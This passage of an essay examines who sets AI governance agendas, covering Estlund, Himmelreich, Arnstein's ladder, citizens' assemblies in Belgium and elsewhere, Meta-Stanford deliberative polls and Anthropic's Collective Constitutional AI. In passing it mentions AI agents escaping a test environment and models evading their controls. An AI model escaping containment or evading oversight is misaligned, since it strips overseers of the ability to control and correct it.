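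In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this entitles them to rule. His reply to a would-be ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his view, political authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Even a requirement as mild as a university degree might select people with biases that nobody has yet identified.

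Knowledge still matters to Estlund. He defends democracy partly because he thinks it tends to make better decisions than chance, and he would not be satisfied with fair procedures that led to terrible results. His argument applies only partly to FLI, which advises people but does not rule them. A group needs no one's permission to publish its opinion. But if a legislature adopts that opinion mainly because eminent people signed it, as Kevin Kiley suggested California should, their expertise takes the place of a public decision.

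Steingrüber and Baum suggest a division of labour. Deciding how an AI system should behave involves identifying the relevant reasons, judging how strong each one is and combining them into a verdict. The public could supply the reasons, for example, and experts could then add any that were missing. Agenda setting belongs mostly to the first stage, where omitting a viewpoint does the most damage because the later stages consider only the reasons already identified.

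Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, and makes five objections:

1. The call does not answer any genuine demand for legitimacy.
2. It duplicates existing institutions, which in a democracy include legislatures, regulators and courts.
3. Participation uses up resources, and this leads to injustice. Unpaid meetings, for instance, are hardest on people with little free time.
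4. A focus on AI is morally short-sighted. A panel could spend months on the software that calculates a benefit without discussing whether the benefit is enough to live on.
5. Participation is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it, since a majority may be content with software that harms a minority.

Himmelreich would instead make the executive and administrative parts of government more democratic. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics in general in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, listing eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible at first sight but mistaken. They accept that democratization may have drawbacks.

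The objection about duplication is only as strong as the institutions it relies on. An American can complain to Congress about an American AI company, but the woman in Nairobi can't vote for anyone with power over the company's headquarters. The other objections are harder to dismiss, though they apply to some of FLI's critics much more than others. They count against holding a public panel for every AI system, but they don't weaken Blue and Hogan's demand for stronger powers to halt harmful uses. Himmelreich's better regulators could presumably exercise those powers.

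### Degrees of participation

Both sides in this debate can use "participation" to mean very different things. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in urban renewal, tried to separate these meanings in a 1969 article, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. She defined participation as citizen power and ranked eight kinds, or rungs, by how much power citizens really had. The last column below applies her rungs to a meeting on AI.

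| Rung, from the bottom | Arnstein's category | At a meeting on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Non-participation | Residents join a committee that exists to approve the organisers' text |
| Therapy | Non-participation | Organisers treat public worries as a condition to cure |
| Informing | Tokenism | Organisers put the talks online |
| Consultation | Tokenism | Anyone can comment, with no promise that it will matter |
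| Placation | Tokenism | A few outsiders get seats, but the organisers can overrule them |
| Partnership | Citizen power | Outsiders and organisers negotiate the programme and the text |
| Delegated power | Citizen power | Outsiders have most of the votes or a veto |
| Citizen control | Citizen power | Outsiders run the meeting and its budget |

In 2017 FLI informed the wider public and consulted it through a web page after the vote. Some of the unions behind the 2026 Pro-Human Declaration probably reached partnership, because they helped draft it. The Cambridge review board is harder to place. It ranks no higher than placation because the council could have rejected its advice, but the council voted unanimously to make that advice law. The ladder ranks formal power, and a body with little formal power can still be influential if politicians need its support.

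Arnstein admitted that she was simplifying and that neither citizens nor officials are all alike. A higher rung is also not always better, though her ladder can suggest that it is. Citizen control makes more sense for a housing project, where the residents are a definite group who must live with the result, than for a scientific question or a subject that concerns everyone on Earth.

*Position: The Right to AI* (2025) argues for a high level of public participation, with the public helping to set AI's objectives and constraints and to decide which risks are acceptable, partly because companies train AI on material that the public produced. Companies often mean much less when they talk about democratizing AI. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues criticise them for using the word without working out how people could govern the technology together.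 The essay opens with a 1950s toy laboratory containing real uranium, which gave the parents who bought it access to nuclear material but no more say over nuclear policy.

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and two colleagues warned against "participation-washing", in which companies involve people to make a project look fair without giving them any control over it. They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images, or who pick out traffic lights to prove to a website that they are human, already take part in building AI, often without pay or without knowing it. Sloane and colleagues wanted companies to recognise this as work. Short consultations can take people's ideas and give them nothing in return, whereas participation as justice requires long-term relationships and a real share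 of power.

Their warning creates a problem for reformers, because outsiders may be unable to tell an honest first attempt at consultation from a cynical one. Gilman's *Democratizing AI*, which reviews experience from anti-poverty and environmental programmes, argues that participation can make decisions more legitimate but can backfire if badly designed. A practical test is whether the organisers say beforehand what participants can change, and afterwards what they did change. FLI's account of Asilomar meets only half of this test, because it leaves out the first draft.

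### The origins of longtermism

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the ideas behind the agenda more than to who gets to set it. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that longtermism is one of seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL. The oldest is transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits. Julian Huxley, who popularised the term, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres trace people, ideas and money from transhumanism through later movements to effective altruism and longtermism.

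They argue that these movements inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual task) and have kept some of the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics. In their view, the race harms marginalised people and concentrates power, while its leaders claim to be protecting humanity. Blue and Hogan rely on this argument when they write that longtermists perpetuate racism, sexism and classism.

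The standard reply is that the origins of a belief don't show whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in software. Few people would reject their results because correlation came from a eugenicist. Julian Huxley's beliefs likewise have no bearing on whether an advanced AI system will escape human control. Technology fortunes fund work on both AI safety and AI ethics, but that doesn't make the findings of either false.

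This reply is correct, but origins can still matter in two ways. First, many estimates of extinction risk are personal judgements with no calculation that others can check, so readers have to decide how far to trust the person making them. An expert's prejudices or investments are relevant to that decision, and they can bias an estimate in either direction. Second, old ideas may survive in a new theory. In a 2002 paper, Nick Bostrom's list of existential risks included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he thought genetic engineering would probably make the problem irrelevant. That entry deserves criticism for what it says, but it does not discredit the other items on his list, such as nuclear war.

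Other criticisms in this literature do not depend on where an idea came from. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers cannot properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it should do, and that they should instead build systems with defined purposes. Blue and Hogan quote the philosopher Alice Crary, who objects that longtermism leaves harmful social and economic structures "critically unexamined". A longtermist cannot answer either point by replying that an idea's origins do not make it false. That reply also does not justify a closed process, since people with true beliefs can still impose their priorities unfairly.

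### A meeting of 150 people

Suppose a charity invites 150 people to spend a weekend on the risk that AI will cause human extinction, and plans to publish a list of research priorities. The danger affects everyone, so on Goodin's principle everyone should have a say. The organisers might approximate this with a worldwide lottery, which on average would select about 27 people from India, 26 from China, six from the United States and one from Britain. Most of Asilomar's guests, by contrast, worked in the United States or Britain.

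A lottery would still miss small groups. If one person in a thousand worldwide did a certain kind of data work, there would be an 86% chance that the 150 included none of them. Organisers who wanted these workers at the meeting would have to invite them, and Táíwò's warning would then apply, because the easiest ones to find would be those who already speak at conferences. It would be better to ask a data workers' union to choose its own delegate.

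Most of the 150 would also know little about how AI systems fail, and technical questions would probably take up much of the weekend. The arguments from knowledge therefore favour a mixed group. It would include researchers who can judge whether a model might evade its controls, including some who doubt that one would, and people who know how warnings get lost in practice, such as nurses, power-grid operators and content moderators. The organisers should find some of these people without asking earlier guests for names.

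None of this obliges the charity to add a session on biased hiring software. A meeting on extinction can openly limit itself to extinction, just as a cancer conference can discuss only cancer without wronging heart patients. The charity would have more to justify if it called its list the priorities for AI as a whole, or said that it spoke for humanity. It would then have decided before anyone arrived that extinction came first, and even a perfectly representative group of guests would be discussing someone else's agenda. FLI had more to justify in 2017 because the principles it published covered AI in general, not only its most extreme risks.

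Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, cautions critics who want to put "the people" in charge instead. He distrusts the idea that a rooted, powerless majority already agrees on what is good and only needs someone to listen. The 150 people in the lottery would disagree about God, the state and the value of economic growth, and probably about extinction too. After the experts speak on the first day, the organisers could let the participants choose the subjects for the second. Some might choose extinction and others jobs, and the charity could publish both lists with the number of people who supported each item.

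## Trials of citizens' assemblies, juries and deliberative polls on AI

Governments, universities and companies have used lotteries to choose members of the public to discuss AI. A citizens' assembly is a group of perhaps 30 to 150 residents who study a question over several days and write recommendations. A citizens' jury does the same with one or two dozen people. In a deliberative poll, several hundred people fill in a questionnaire, discuss the subject for a day or a weekend, and fill in the same questionnaire again. An assembly gives its members more chance to affect the agenda, because they write their own recommendations, while people in a poll rate proposals that somebody else has written.

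### How an assembly works

Most assemblies follow roughly the same steps:

1. A sponsor, such as a ministry, chooses the question and hires a specialist firm to run the event.
2. The firm writes to thousands of people picked at random. Most of them ignore the letter.
3. From those who volunteer, the firm draws a group that matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education.
4. The members hear from experts and question them.
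5. They discuss the subject in small groups, with facilitators who make sure that everyone gets a turn.
6. They write recommendations and vote on them.
7. The sponsor receives the recommendations and may reply.

The members have most control over the discussion and the writing. Other people choose the question and the experts, and decide what happens to the recommendations.

Organisers match the panel to the population because a small random sample can easily miss small minorities. If a minority makes up 2% of a country, a randomly drawn panel of 60 has about a 30% chance (0.98 to the power 60) of including nobody from it, and a panel of 150 has about a 5% chance. Reserving seats, which statisticians call stratification, removes this risk. But one person in a reserved seat can't show what the whole minority thinks, and organisers can reserve seats only for groups they have thought of.

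Belgium's German-speaking community, which is less than 1% of the population, shows how hard it can be to include a small group. The organisers of a 2024 panel wanted two of the 60 members to come from this community, so they sent 200 extra invitations to its towns. Their final table of languages lists 35 Dutch speakers and 25 French speakers, so if anyone came from the German-speaking towns, the organisers must have counted them under another language.

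### Belgium's panel of 2024

Belgium's citizens' panel is the best documented assembly on AI. During the country's rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in early 2024, its foreign ministry asked 60 residents for their views. They met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April. The Belgian Presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes the selection in detail. The organisers sent 16,200 letters and got 1,170 replies, a response rate of 7%.

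Poorer people are less likely to volunteer, so the organisers sent half the letters to people in less favourable circumstances. They also reserved about a third of the seats for people aged 16 to 24, many of whom were about to vote in a European election for the first time. Members received €320 for the six days, child care and, if they lived far away, a hotel. All 60 turned up on the first day and only three dropped out. Even so, 47% of the members had a higher education, against a target of 41%, and 16% had not reached upper secondary school, against a target of 22%.

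Members first watched demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, discussed their reactions and chose the subjects they wanted to explore. Speakers then answered their questions. The organisers gave no opening briefing on what AI is, because they thought it would impose a "framework" on the discussion.

The members agreed almost unanimously on nine messages. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, schools to teach children to use it critically, and a human to be involved in decisions. They worried about AI's environmental footprint and the power of a few mostly foreign companies. They suggested that a tax on robots might pay for retraining. One man abstained on the message about human involvement because he felt he'd had too little chance to take part in the debate, though he agreed with the message.

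None of the nine messages is about extinction, but this is weak evidence that ordinary people, left to themselves, would choose a different agenda from FLI's, because the organisers set the questions. One of the three questions was what European governments and companies should focus on "over the next five years", which gave participants little reason to discuss superintelligence. The panel also met two years before agents from OpenAI escaped from a test environment.

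### Whether the organisers steered the result

Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, accuse the organisers of using the public to build support for existing EU policies that suited large technology companies. Both researchers attended every session, but they could follow only the French-speaking groups when the members split up.

Petit and Oleart's best evidence is about who set the limits of the discussion. The organisers asked how AI should develop in Europe, but not whether it should. The panel heard from more than 40 experts, mostly from universities, consultancies and business. Petit and Oleart saw no critical experts from trade unions or from groups that campaign on data rights and labour, and nobody discussed data workers in poorer countries. A reading list for members included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division. When one member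 asked why speakers kept mentioning Ukraine but never Israel's use of AI in war, a moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else.

The organisers also changed the speakers for the last weekend. According to Petit and Oleart, the organisers were concerned that members had been very critical of AI in the early sessions and wanted to "re-balance" this. That is hard to reconcile with the organisers' reason for giving no briefing, which was to let citizens decide the direction themselves.

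It also makes the panel's before-and-after survey hard to interpret. Members rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and belief that it threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The organisers took these figures to confirm that citizens' panels transform people's attitudes. But there was no control group, so the change may have come from the discussions, the choice of speakers or the news. The fall in concern about employment is especially odd, since the members' own text warns of lost pay, rising unemployment and a threat to many professions.

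Petit and Oleart are less convincing about the result. They say that calls for private investment, low taxes and partnerships with business dominated the economic proposals, and that the members gave the environment little attention. Yet the members suggested a robot tax, called AI monopolies unsustainable, and devoted a separate message to the environment, proposing that polluters should pay.

The members also disagreed with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which negotiators had agreed two months before the panel first met. According to FPS Foreign Affairs, the Belgian foreign ministry, the Act treated deepfakes as a limited risk and the members wanted a higher rating. Press Club Brussels carried a statement acknowledging "some distance" between citizens' concerns and the Act, on the environment as well as deepfakes. The sponsor probably would not have publicised this if it had wanted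 only praise. The organisers seem to have had more influence over which subjects came up than over what members concluded.

The European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds gives Petit and Oleart a stronger case. The Commission asked 150 EU citizens what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". Some might have preferred to ask whether public money should go into virtual worlds at all. Members watched a promotional video by the carmaker Renault, with no critical view to balance it. An improvised comedy troupe answered their questions alongside the experts. In the last working session, one member was still asking for a definition of the metaverse. Only one of the 23 recommendations called for binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies.

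The consultancy Missions Publiques ran both panels and had lobbied the Commission to hold one on technology. Firms like this have useful experience, but they need governments to keep hiring them, so they have a reason to avoid embarrassing a client.

### Assemblies in Britain, Switzerland and the United States

Connected by Data, a British campaign group, held a People's Panel on AI in November 2023, when the government was hosting its AI Safety Summit. The panel's 11 members followed public events around the summit, which was closed to them. Tim Davies of Connected by Data attended the launch of the Belgian results, and writes in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (Davies, 2024) that many of the nine messages resonate with the British panel's findings. If two panels with different organisers reach similar conclusions, the organisers probably did not invent them. But the members may have been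 reading similar news, and Davies was comparing the Belgian results with his own group's.

Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the French hosts opened an online consultation to everyone. More than 10,000 people took part, far more than an assembly could hold. But a consultation without a lottery mostly attracts people who already care about the subject, and gives them little chance to hear from experts or change their minds.

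In 2025 EPFL, a Swiss technical university, assembled 40 randomly selected people from French-speaking Switzerland. They made 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and human control, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. The university had also surveyed 734 residents beforehand, which makes it possible to check whether the 40 were unusual. The AI Center says it produces independent scientific knowledge. It is more independent than a company, but because its people work on AI, they are unlikely to have started by asking whether Switzerland needs AI.

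In spring 2026, Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, took up a narrower subject by asking 29 randomly selected residents how its own administration should use AI. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that they worked for about 40 hours over three weekends. Although a county can't tell OpenAI how to train a model, it can decide what its staff may use one for. Like the Cambridge review board in 1976, the residents were therefore advising a body that could carry out their recommendations. The Belgian panel addressed its messages to the whole of society, so nobody in particular had to act on them.

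### Deliberative polls with company sponsors

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run most of the large deliberative polls on AI, several of them with Meta. In October 2023 the lab brought together 1,545 people online in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares them with another 1,108 people who answered the same questionnaires without joining the discussions.

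Views moved most clearly on whether a chatbot should use someone's past conversations without telling them. Opposition rose in all four countries.

| Country | Opposed before | Opposed after | Change in average support beyond the control group's | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 43% | 57% | −1.15 | Yes |
| Germany | 49% | 62% | −0.46 | No |
| Spain | 36% | 47% | −0.49 | Yes |
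| United States | 36% | 52% | −0.60 | Yes |

Average support among the German participants fell by 0.91 points, but it also fell by about 0.45 points in the German control group, which held no discussions. Something in the news may have made people warier, or answering the same question twice may have made them think harder. Without the control group, Stanford would have attributed about twice as much change to the discussion as it seems to have caused.

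Most opinions hardly changed. Chang and colleagues compared the two groups on 36 proposals in each of four countries and found significant differences in 30 of the 144 comparisons, where about seven would be expected by chance. They reasonably point out that it is also useful to know that an opinion survives a weekend of counterarguments. But for most of these proposals, an ordinary survey would have given Meta much the same answer at a lower cost.

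Participants also became more positive about AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 66% to 75% in Spain and from 50% to 54% in the United States. The Belgian members had moved in the same direction. People may be reassured as they become more familiar with AI, or they may answer politely because their hosts treated them well. Either way, the results are discouraging for critics who hope that wider participation will slow AI down.

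Meta chose the subject with Stanford and a British consultancy, the Behavioural Insights Team, and picked the four countries itself. An advisory committee checked the briefing material and provided many of the experts. Participants could write questions for the experts, but they could not add to the 38 proposals, which were on matters such as how human a chatbot should seem and whether it may offend people. None addressed who should own the technology or how companies should treat the workers who filter its output. Participants still raised lost jobs as a risk, although nobody had asked them to vote on the subject.

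In October 2024 Meta and Stanford held a similar forum with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and about 1,000 in a control group. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that most participants wanted AI agents to ask for consent and be open about what they were doing. The forum was an improvement on guest lists with nobody from Africa or South Asia. But participants deliberated in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, which would have excluded Nigerians who spoke only Hausa and South Africans who spoke only Zulu. The 19 proposals were again about how a product should treat its users, so the forum sought Africans' opinions as customers but not as data workers.

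By November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft had also joined. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. They were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and more cautious about medical and financial ones, but accepted some of the riskier uses if the agent had to get approval before finishing. Academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing material for balance, and some also served as experts.

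Those checks guard against misleading information, but they come after someone has chosen the subject. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists its guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users "see the most value" in them. The company might have asked the second question in ordinary market research, even without the forum.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a more political poll that Stanford ran in October 2025, on a Colorado law about software that makes decisions on jobs, housing and health care. The participants discussed consumers' rights and developers' legal duties, which Meta's forums had left out. The national group had 202 people, with a control group of 273, and the Colorado group had 52, with a control group of 67. In a group of 52, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 14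 points, so only a large change of opinion among the Coloradans could be distinguished from chance.

The table shows who controlled the agenda in the four events for which this is clearest.

| Event | Who chose the question | Who chose or checked the information | What participants could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian panel, 2024 | The foreign ministry and its contractors | The organisers, advised by an oversight committee | Their own text, on subjects they picked |
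| EU virtual worlds panel, 2023 | The European Commission | The Commission, its contractors and a committee of experts | Their own recommendations |
| Meta forum, 2023 | Meta, Stanford and a consultancy | An advisory committee | Ratings of 38 ready-made proposals |
| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | Stanford and six companies | Academics and non-profits | Ratings of proposals |

In every case the sponsor or its partners chose the question. The public had the most influence over the agenda in Belgium, where members could decide which parts of the subject to discuss.

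### Who volunteers

People invited by lottery can decline to take part. In Belgium, 93% of those who received a letter did not volunteer. Meta's 2023 forum recruited from people who had already signed up to answer surveys for the polling firm YouGov, so it involved no lottery of the whole population. YouGov interviewed 16,344 of them, and about 9% took part in the discussions.

Organisers reply that they correct for this. The Belgian team selected participants to match the population on several traits, and Stanford gave more weight to answers from under-represented groups. Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative" and apply the results to each country's general population.

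The American participants may not have been representative of the public. By the poll's own figures, about 60% of them had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, whereas a Pew Research Center survey a few months later found that only 23% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Stanford weighted the results by age, sex, education and race, which would not fully correct for an interest in chatbots. Users and non-users had broadly similar views on the proposals, which makes the imbalance less of a concern, but non-users who volunteered for a weekend of discussing chatbots may differ from those who did not volunteer.

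The control group does not solve this problem, because Stanford also drew it from people who had said they were interested. Researchers can use it to test whether the discussions changed volunteers' minds, but not whether volunteers think like everyone else. Even for the first test, the two groups were not always comparable. About 39% of those invited to the discussions completed the event, compared with 74% of the control group. In Germany, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the discussions began.

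In Germany, support changed most for the proposal that chatbots rely on the user's national organisations as sources. Participants began 0.7 points below the control group, and their support then rose by one point more than the control group's. Some of that rise may be unusual first answers moving back towards the average.

People also drop out of these trials. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that 271 of the 570 people in a deliberative poll's participant and control groups completed the final survey. If those who left were bored or unconvinced, the results would overstate enthusiasm.

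Self-selection is still a smaller problem here than at Asilomar, where guests had to be known to the hosts as well as willing to come. The Belgian members included two people whose education had ended at primary school, and FLI would have been very unlikely to invite them by any of its methods.

### Whether anyone acts on the recommendations

The Belgian members presented their messages to politicians on 25 May 2024. In a video, the prime minister told them that they had been heard and invited them to his office. A senior Commission official said the report would be "useful to the next Commission", and Dragoş Tudorache, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, said their ideas on education were new. None of them named a law or budget that would change. EU leaders adopted their priorities for 2024–2029 a month later, which left very little time for anyone to take up the messages.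 The organisers had also steered members towards describing how AI might develop rather than telling the EU what to do, reasoning that detailed advice would soon be out of date. Broad visions stay relevant for longer, but a government can agree with them without acting on them.

Companies have promised even less. Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer at Cohere, said the 2025 results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Meta said that consulting the public was an important step towards understanding what people expect, but did not commit to any of the findings. The Hoover Institution describes a symposium it held with the Stanford lab in December 2025, where people from Meta and Cohere and two members of Congress discussed public attitudes to AI. Such meetings may help, but they do not oblige anyone to act. A company could cite the forum as support if it already planned to ask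 users for approval, and ignore it otherwise. To show that a forum changed a product, a company would have to publish its plans before the forum met.

Taiwan has a better claim to have acted on a public deliberation. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists a March 2024 poll of about 450 people there on using AI to protect the integrity of information. Scammers were then filling social media with fake celebrity advertisements, and four months after the poll the legislature passed a law requiring online platforms to verify their advertisers. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, has credited the poll with preparing the way for the law. The government was already under pressure over the scams and might have passed a similar law anyway. But the poll dealt with a problem the government wanted to solve and could, which is also why Snohomish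 County's assembly looks more promising than Belgium's.

The most direct example of an assembly's work becoming law concerns homelessness rather than AI. In July 2024 the Paris city council adopted a bill drafted by the city's permanent Citizens' Assembly. Claudia Chwalisz, whose organisation DemocracyNext promotes such assemblies, describes the process in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a collection of essays by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues. Members met politicians and civil servants three times and turned 43 ideas into 20 measures, agreeing the wording "to the comma". Opposition parties could attend throughout. The city had written the assembly into its rules in 2021, which made it harder for officials to ignore. The city also promised to review progress after a year.

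Chwalisz contrasts this with the usual practice, in which an assembly hands over its recommendations and nobody acts on them. However, officials who help with the drafting, as in Paris, can also talk members out of awkward ideas. Some of the 43 were merged, and Chwalisz says the aim was to understand what would work, not simply to cut. An AI company or regulator could copy the method, but a company would have more reason than a city council to judge expensive ideas impractical.

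Some critics oppose making an assembly's decisions binding. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, argues that everyone else would have to defer blindly to a few people they did not choose. "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many," she writes. Supporters usually answer that assemblies add to elected government and do not replace it, but this meets Lafont's objection only if politicians may ignore what an assembly recommends. As a middle course, sponsors could promise to reply publicly to each recommendation and give reasons for any they reject. Voters could then judge those reasons, and assembly members would know that somebody had read their work.

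Campaigners now want assemblies to be permanent or global. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report urging the British government to set up a standing assembly on AI and society. A standing assembly could choose some of its own questions, which none of the panels on AI has been able to do. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants international AI governance to include community assemblies and global deliberation. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, goes furthest by proposing an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

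If an assembly were independent, Meta or a ministry could not choose its question and speakers. Somebody would still have to choose them, pay for interpreters and travel, and recruit participants in countries with no reliable list of residents. If the assembly voted to slow AI development, it would need the same governments and companies to carry out the decision. They would be more likely to do so if they had agreed beforehand to take part, but they would probably ask for some say over the question in return.

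## Public input schemes run by AI companies

An AI company that asks the public how its chatbot should behave can act on the answers itself by changing the chatbot's rules or training, whereas a citizens' assembly usually has to persuade someone else to act on its advice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each tested ways of collecting such advice, separately from the deliberative polls that Meta and other companies sponsored. In some of these tests, participants could raise their own topics, while in others they were only asked to judge material the company had prepared.

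### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

Companies often shape a chatbot's behaviour by paying people to pick the better of two answers. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, instead uses a written list of principles called a constitution. A grader model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns from those choices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, points out that the public can understand and debate a list of principles more easily than the choices of paid workers. Members of the public could also write such a list themselves.

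Anthropic's staff had written the constitution for its chatbot, Claude. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and Anthropic's web article of the same name lists the judgement calls behind them with unusual candour.

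The sample roughly matched American adults on age, sex, income and region, but not on race, which the survey firm did not track in a usable way. The organisers also required participants to have read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in early trials had written off-topic statements. This filter made the exercise run better, but it excluded people who take no interest in AI and may still have to deal with it at work or in a benefits office.

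The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them from Anthropic's constitution. After 30 votes, participants could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of fewer than 40 per person.

The Collective Intelligence Project alone decided which statements to keep, and it kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, but also statements it considered irrelevant or technically infeasible. One of these would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI. That may be a bad idea, but the exercise had no room to consider who may use a product, which is a bigger question than how the product talks. Participants also could not vote on whether Anthropic should build more powerful models. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that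 their work did not cover a company's wider decisions and could distract people from those decisions.

### Group-aware consensus

Polis groups people with similar voting records, and in this exercise it found two groups. The organisers then gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus", which is calculated by estimating the share of each group that agrees with the statement and multiplying the shares for all the groups together.

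Suppose one group has 900 members and the other has 100.

| | Agreement in group of 900 | Agreement in group of 100 | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 80% | 70% | 79% | 0.56 |
| Statement B | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.19 |

Statement B would win an ordinary vote, but statement A gets a far higher score because the formula ignores the size of the groups.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The formula partly prevents this, since a big group can't outvote a small one. But it protects only groups that the software identifies by how their members vote. Suppose blind people make up 2% of each group, and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement would score 0.96 (0.98 × 0.98), equal to the highest score in the real exercise.

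Both statements in the table would have missed the cut-off, which was 0.723. The organisers chose that figure so that the public's constitution would contain 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They did this to avoid technical problems in training, but as a result the length of Anthropic's constitution determined how much public agreement a statement needed to be included.

This standard is so strict that a statement supported by 85% of each group would fall just short. In the raw data, which included some invalid entries, the groups had 708 and 386 members. Even if everyone in the larger group agreed with a statement, 28% of the smaller group, or about 10% of all participants, could keep it out. The 90% rule at Asilomar gave a veto to a minority of almost the same size.

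The results were also similar. Under the public's constitution, the chatbot should choose the response that "has the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "least scary". The organisers dropped a statement putting the common good above individual rights and another putting individual liberty above collective welfare, because the groups disagreed about them. That conflict arises whenever somebody asks a chatbot about compulsory vaccination. Huang and colleagues admit that they left such trade-offs to the model.

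### How the public's list differed from Anthropic's

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the public's 75 principles beside the company's 58. Anthropic estimates that about half the concepts overlap. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility than the company did, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

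The lists allow a rare comparison between the priorities of developers and outsiders who had the same task. The public's list opposes racist and sexist remarks and discrimination, which FLI's principles of 2017 and 2026 do not mention. Anthropic's own list also covers racism and sexism. The public's list shows that opposition to discrimination can be included even under a strict consensus rule. However, the organisers had supplied the statement "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and people can agree on politeness more easily than on what to do about hiring software.

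Two of the public's principles are directly about AI threatening humanity or ruling over people, compared with about a dozen of Anthropic's that deal with threats to humanity, the pursuit of power, or an AI system putting its own interests first. This looks like the gap that FLI's critics describe, but the counts exaggerate it because the organisers merged similar statements from the public, while Anthropic's list contains repetition.

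The critics would be less pleased that four of Anthropic's principles tell the chatbot to avoid offending people from non-Western or poorer societies, while the public's list has nothing similar. A few employees in California had protected foreigners better, at least on paper, than a broad sample of Americans did. In Pitkin's terms, the employees gave those foreigners some substantive representation without resembling them.

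### What happened to the chatbot

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one of which drew on public input. They scored almost the same on tests of knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a test for social bias, with especially large improvements on disability and physical appearance. Anthropic calls the overall difference clear but small.

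The two published accounts disagree on harmlessness. Anthropic's article reports no significant difference between the models, while the later paper reports a barely significant one and is inconsistent about which model did better.

The public's model expressed opinions 2 to 3 percentage points further from those of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the model with Anthropic's constitution did. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often, as a chatbot might if the public had told it to be impartial. It was more forthcoming on factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

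None of these tests measured whether the models followed their constitutions. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The public could therefore get a principle into a constitution without changing how the chatbot behaves.

### The Recursive Public project

In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme paid ten outside teams to try out ways of involving the public. One team brought together the London think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023) describe its work in *Recursive Public*. "Recursive" refers to feeding the results of one discussion into the next, because a single consultation on AI would soon be out of date.

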